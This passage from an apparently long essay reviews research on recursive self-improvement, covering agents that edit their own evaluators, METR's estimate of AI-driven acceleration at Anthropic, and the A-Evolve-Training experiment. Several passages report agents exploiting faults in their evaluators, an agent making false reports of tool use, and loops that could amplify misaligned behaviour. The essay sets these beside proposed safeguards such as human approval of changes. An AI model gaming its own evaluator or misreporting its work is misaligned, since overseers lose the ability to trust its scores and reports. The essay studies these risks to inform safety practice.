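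Even so, the examples test the evaluator only on work that resembles them. In a comparison system with fixed evaluators, a reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues responded by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time. But equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, and no human reviewers read the AI-written ones.

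With the same search budget, the writing agent's average acceptance rate from four AI reviewers was 39%, compared with 22% for an agent from the system with fixed evaluators. Without the reviewer from the writing agent's own system, the rates were 42% and 26%. But the four reviewers accepted between 2% and 81% of the new agent's papers, so the average is a poor measure of the papers' quality. In mathematics, the best proof-writing agent scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-built system. Without the grader from the agent's own system, the agent scored 4.03 and the human-built system 4.08.

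The clearest success was in programming, where an evolving code reviewer guided the search and ordinary tests measured the result. The final agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent found without the reviewer. A changing evaluator can therefore be useful, but the evidence is most convincing when there is also a fixed evaluator.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 14 of the 90 studies that called their own systems recursive self-improvement let the system change its evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes.

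### The safety version of the thesis

The safety argument against self-modification applies even if self-modification is productive. If anything, a loop that works well is the greater worry, because it may produce systems that are better at finding faults in their evaluators. Wang expects more capable agents to exploit such faults faster. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, a loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over successive generations. Someone could therefore support both more funding for this research and strict limits on how people run it.

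Bengio's proposed ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is the most restrictive proposal considered here. Zhang and colleagues prefer to continue the research with precautions. They ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, let the agents change only their own Python code, and kept a record of every version. They also suggest exploring designs in which an unmodifiable part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest. They think self-modification might even make agents safer if the evaluation rewarded safety, and the agent that partly fixed its false reports of tool use is a small example.

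Human approval of each change would be practical for some current loops. The main AIDE² run accepted seven rewrites in eight days, so an engineer could have read them all. If a loop accepted 100 changes a day, reading each for five minutes would take more than eight hours, so the most successful loops might be the hardest for people to review. Reading the changes may also not be enough, since Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code harder to understand. A reviewer who relies only on the score adds no protection against a faulty evaluator.

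The cases in this section give the strongest support for protecting the evaluator, but protecting it leaves more work for people. In the robotics experiment, only people could change the evaluators, tests and memory system. They made 113 repairs, about two for every change the loop accepted. When the robot's coding agent refused to make a change and explained why, its explanation often pointed to a real fault in this machinery. Wang concludes that future systems should be able to improve the machinery too, subject to separate tests, such as replaying old decisions under the proposed evaluator to see which ones change and why.

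A reasonable compromise is to let agents propose repairs to an evaluator but have people decide whether to install them. This would keep useful repairs like the one in AIDE² without giving the agent control over its own grade. Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend that researchers record what changed in an evaluator, why, who authorised it, and the scores before and after on a fixed reference. They propose this as good scientific practice, but it would also help with safety.

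The case for limiting autonomous self-improvement itself relies more on expectations about future systems. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in their agents, which worked on narrow tasks under close supervision. It is also unclear whether a self-modifying improver exploits its evaluator more than a fixed one does, because none of these experiments compares the two. Researchers could run both and count how many of the changes accepted in each run raised the score without improving the work.

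## What AI-assisted development at the laboratories shows

The companies that train the base models run the largest efforts to improve AI with AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their current models do much of the work of building the next ones. If this counts as self-modification, some of the most successful projects in the field depend on it, and advice to avoid it would be hard to take seriously.

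Most AI-assisted development at the laboratories is better described as "indirect recursive improvement", Yampolskiy's term, than as self-modification. When an agent like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own harness, the changed agent can make the next edit. When Claude writes code for training its successor, the Claude that wrote the code doesn't change. People at the company set the aims, train and test a separate model, and decide whether to use it.

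The company as a whole does have a loop, though, in which researchers, their tools and their models together produce replacements for the models every few months. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) says a system makes a "recursive gain" if it helps produce a successor that can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, a definition that fits both a company and an agent. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a growing share of work done by AI doesn't establish that such gains continue from one successor to the next. People could simply have handed over tasks without the research going any faster.

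### How much of the work the models do

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

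Amdahl's law limits how much AI-written code speeds up research, because writing code is only part of the work and people have to check the extra code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

A newer figure is meant to cover research as well as code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" refers to Anthropic's automation level AL4, at which Claude still works under human supervision. It doesn't mean that Claude chooses the company's research programme.

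Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so any tendency to overstate Claude's part would inflate the result. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much faster the work is going. If researchers finish the same 100 projects at the same pace as before, and Claude leads another 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of all the projects without speeding up the original 100.

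OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

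### METR's estimate of the acceleration

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's estimate, cited earlier, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic invited METR to make the assessment. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens to run them.

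METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

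Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

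METR acknowledged weaknesses in the index. It covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement on other tasks. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later period look fast by comparison. The result also depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that, judging only by released models, one could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

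Staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity in informal Slack polls, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

Readers can't check most of the case for METR's conclusions. Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR said the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap"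 for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the 80% as one group's judgement about evidence that the public can't assess.

METR's judgement is more credible because it has been willing to criticise Anthropic, the company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support the company's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

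Staff told METR that AI contributes to research mainly by assisting people, and much less by working fully autonomously. The estimated acceleration therefore came from people directing the models and deciding what to keep. It shows that better models can speed up the building of still better ones, a premise of the case for self-improvement. It is not direct evidence that Anthropic would have gone faster by letting an agent rewrite itself.

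### Whether Anthropic and METR disagree

In September Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's "about twice as fast" is a different measure, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

METR's headline figure includes acceleration from every cause. If progress rose from 100 units a year to 190 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributed 72 of the extra 90 units. On its own, AI would have raised progress to 172 units a year, about 1.7 times the original rate. METR's central estimates therefore imply that AI alone sped up progress by a little less than twofold, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding.

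The timing also differs. Infobae reports that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave a total acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR got a higher figure because it added data from newer, unreleased models. Anthropic also asked whether the acceleration was sustained, and a recent jump in a few models' scores may not last.

But the estimate is uncertain enough to allow disagreement. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives an AI-attributable acceleration of about 2.4 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

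### When a loop can sustain itself

Even a lasting twofold acceleration could depend on a company hiring more people and buying more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in such outside inputs. Their basic loop has three links:

1. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same training compute.
2. More capable models add to the company's effective research effort.
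3. More research effort produces better algorithms, although each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

They measure the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of the three is greater than one:

r × e × c > 1

Here *c* is the gain in capability from better algorithms, *e* is the gain in research effort from better models, and *r* is the return to research, which accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A low value for one can offset a high value for another. For example, if models improved enormously but research still had to wait for scarce chips, *e* would be small and the loop would fade.

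Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *r* is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both been roughly tripling each year. At that value, if better algorithms double efficiency, so that the same model needs half the training compute, research effort also has to double to keep progress going at the same rate.

They put *c* at about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). If each point makes research 9% more productive, research effort rises by a factor of about 1.5 (1.09^4.5). It needed to double, so progress slows unless people and chips make up the difference. For the loop to keep going by itself, each point would have to add about 15% to research productivity. (That is the paper's logarithmic measure, and the equivalent compound rate is nearer 17%.)

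The 9% is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for the period since early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index, and Anthropic staff more recently reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger.

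This is compatible with METR's finding, because a loop can greatly speed up progress without sustaining itself. With these numbers, the loop returns about 56% of each gain as a further gain. If hiring and new chips alone would improve algorithms by 10% a year, feedback would eventually add 5.6 points, then 3.1, then smaller amounts, bringing the total to about 23% a year. Progress would be more than twice as fast, but it would stop accelerating if the outside inputs stopped growing.

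By this calculation, it might also take little to cross the threshold. Anthropic's staff reported about twice the productivity gain with the newest internal model that they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, that doubling would meet the condition if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher on the index. There are good reasons to doubt it, because staff time is only one input to research and an influential 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that AI tools had made experienced programmers slower. Still, Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold is less than twice their estimate of 9%, whereas Naam thought the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger.

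An average over a year and a half can also hide a change in either direction. Models may become more useful for research as they improve, as Cunningham and colleagues expect. Or the loop may speed up for a while and then reach a limit. If the code that runs on the chips is already at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, however good it gets. AlphaEvolve's savings in Gemini's training are limited in this way.

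The compute needed for experiments may also limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments, so adding AI researchers may just mean longer waits for chips. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had no confidence in this conclusion.

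Progress might also accelerate only on tasks that a computer can check. A model could become much better at finding faster algorithms while improving slowly at work that is harder to grade. The research loop might then sustain itself without the wider economy accelerating similarly.

A direct measurement would be more convincing than any of these calculations. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to research productivity. A laboratory could give similar teams the same computing budget and randomly assign each team an older or a newer model. This would be a swap test of the model's contribution to the company's improver.

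### Agents that train a model

The laboratories' loops are hard to study because people, models and budgets all change at once. A smaller experiment at Amazon ran without human intervention. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improved the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter language model from NVIDIA's Nemotron series. Post-training is the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. The task came from a public competition on logic puzzles.

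People wrote the initial training code and the rules. The system then ran four rounds over several weeks:

1. Eight identical agents each received a fresh copy of the original training code. One ran it unchanged, to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change.
2. The agents edited the code and data, trained models and recorded the results.
3. Another agent combined the results into a report, along with scores from the competition's public leaderboard.
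4. A "meta agent" used the report to rewrite the instructions for the next round. It could not change the rules that governed its own work.

The table gives the best scores, both on the system's internal test and on the leaderboard:

| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Original training code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

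The final score of 0.86 put the system eighth among about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, just behind the best human entry at 0.87. That is impressive for agents working without human help during the run. Shi and colleagues call the leaderboard score held-out, but leaderboard results guided the search after each round. Some of the six-point gain may therefore reflect fit to that particular test, and a private set of puzzles would be a better check.

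In the third round, the agents raised the internal score by nine points, largely by training on one kind of puzzle, but the leaderboard score rose by only one point. The meta agent then told the next round to look for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery about the research process itself. But people had made that discovery easier, because their fixed rules already instructed the meta agent to trust the leaderboard and watch the gap between the two scores.

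The new instructions permanently changed how the system searched, so the experiment includes a modest form of self-modification. It doesn't show that the later instructions were better than the earlier ones, because Shi and colleagues ran only one campaign and no swap test. They also found that more freedom could hurt. In an earlier design, specialised agents built on one another's unfinished work, and errors and chance variation accumulated until the results were no longer comparable. The version that worked started from the same human-written code every time.

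*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a system that revises both the training process and the tools that diagnose problems in it. On a software task, the system did 4.39 percentage points better than a training method designed by people. The comparison was between complete systems, so it doesn't show how much revising the diagnostic tools contributed.

A-Evolve-Training also wasn't recursive in the way the laboratories' loops are, because each round started from the same Nemotron model and the improved model never helped train the next one. Anthropic soon uses a better model to help develop its successor, but the company's figures still can't isolate the gain from that step.
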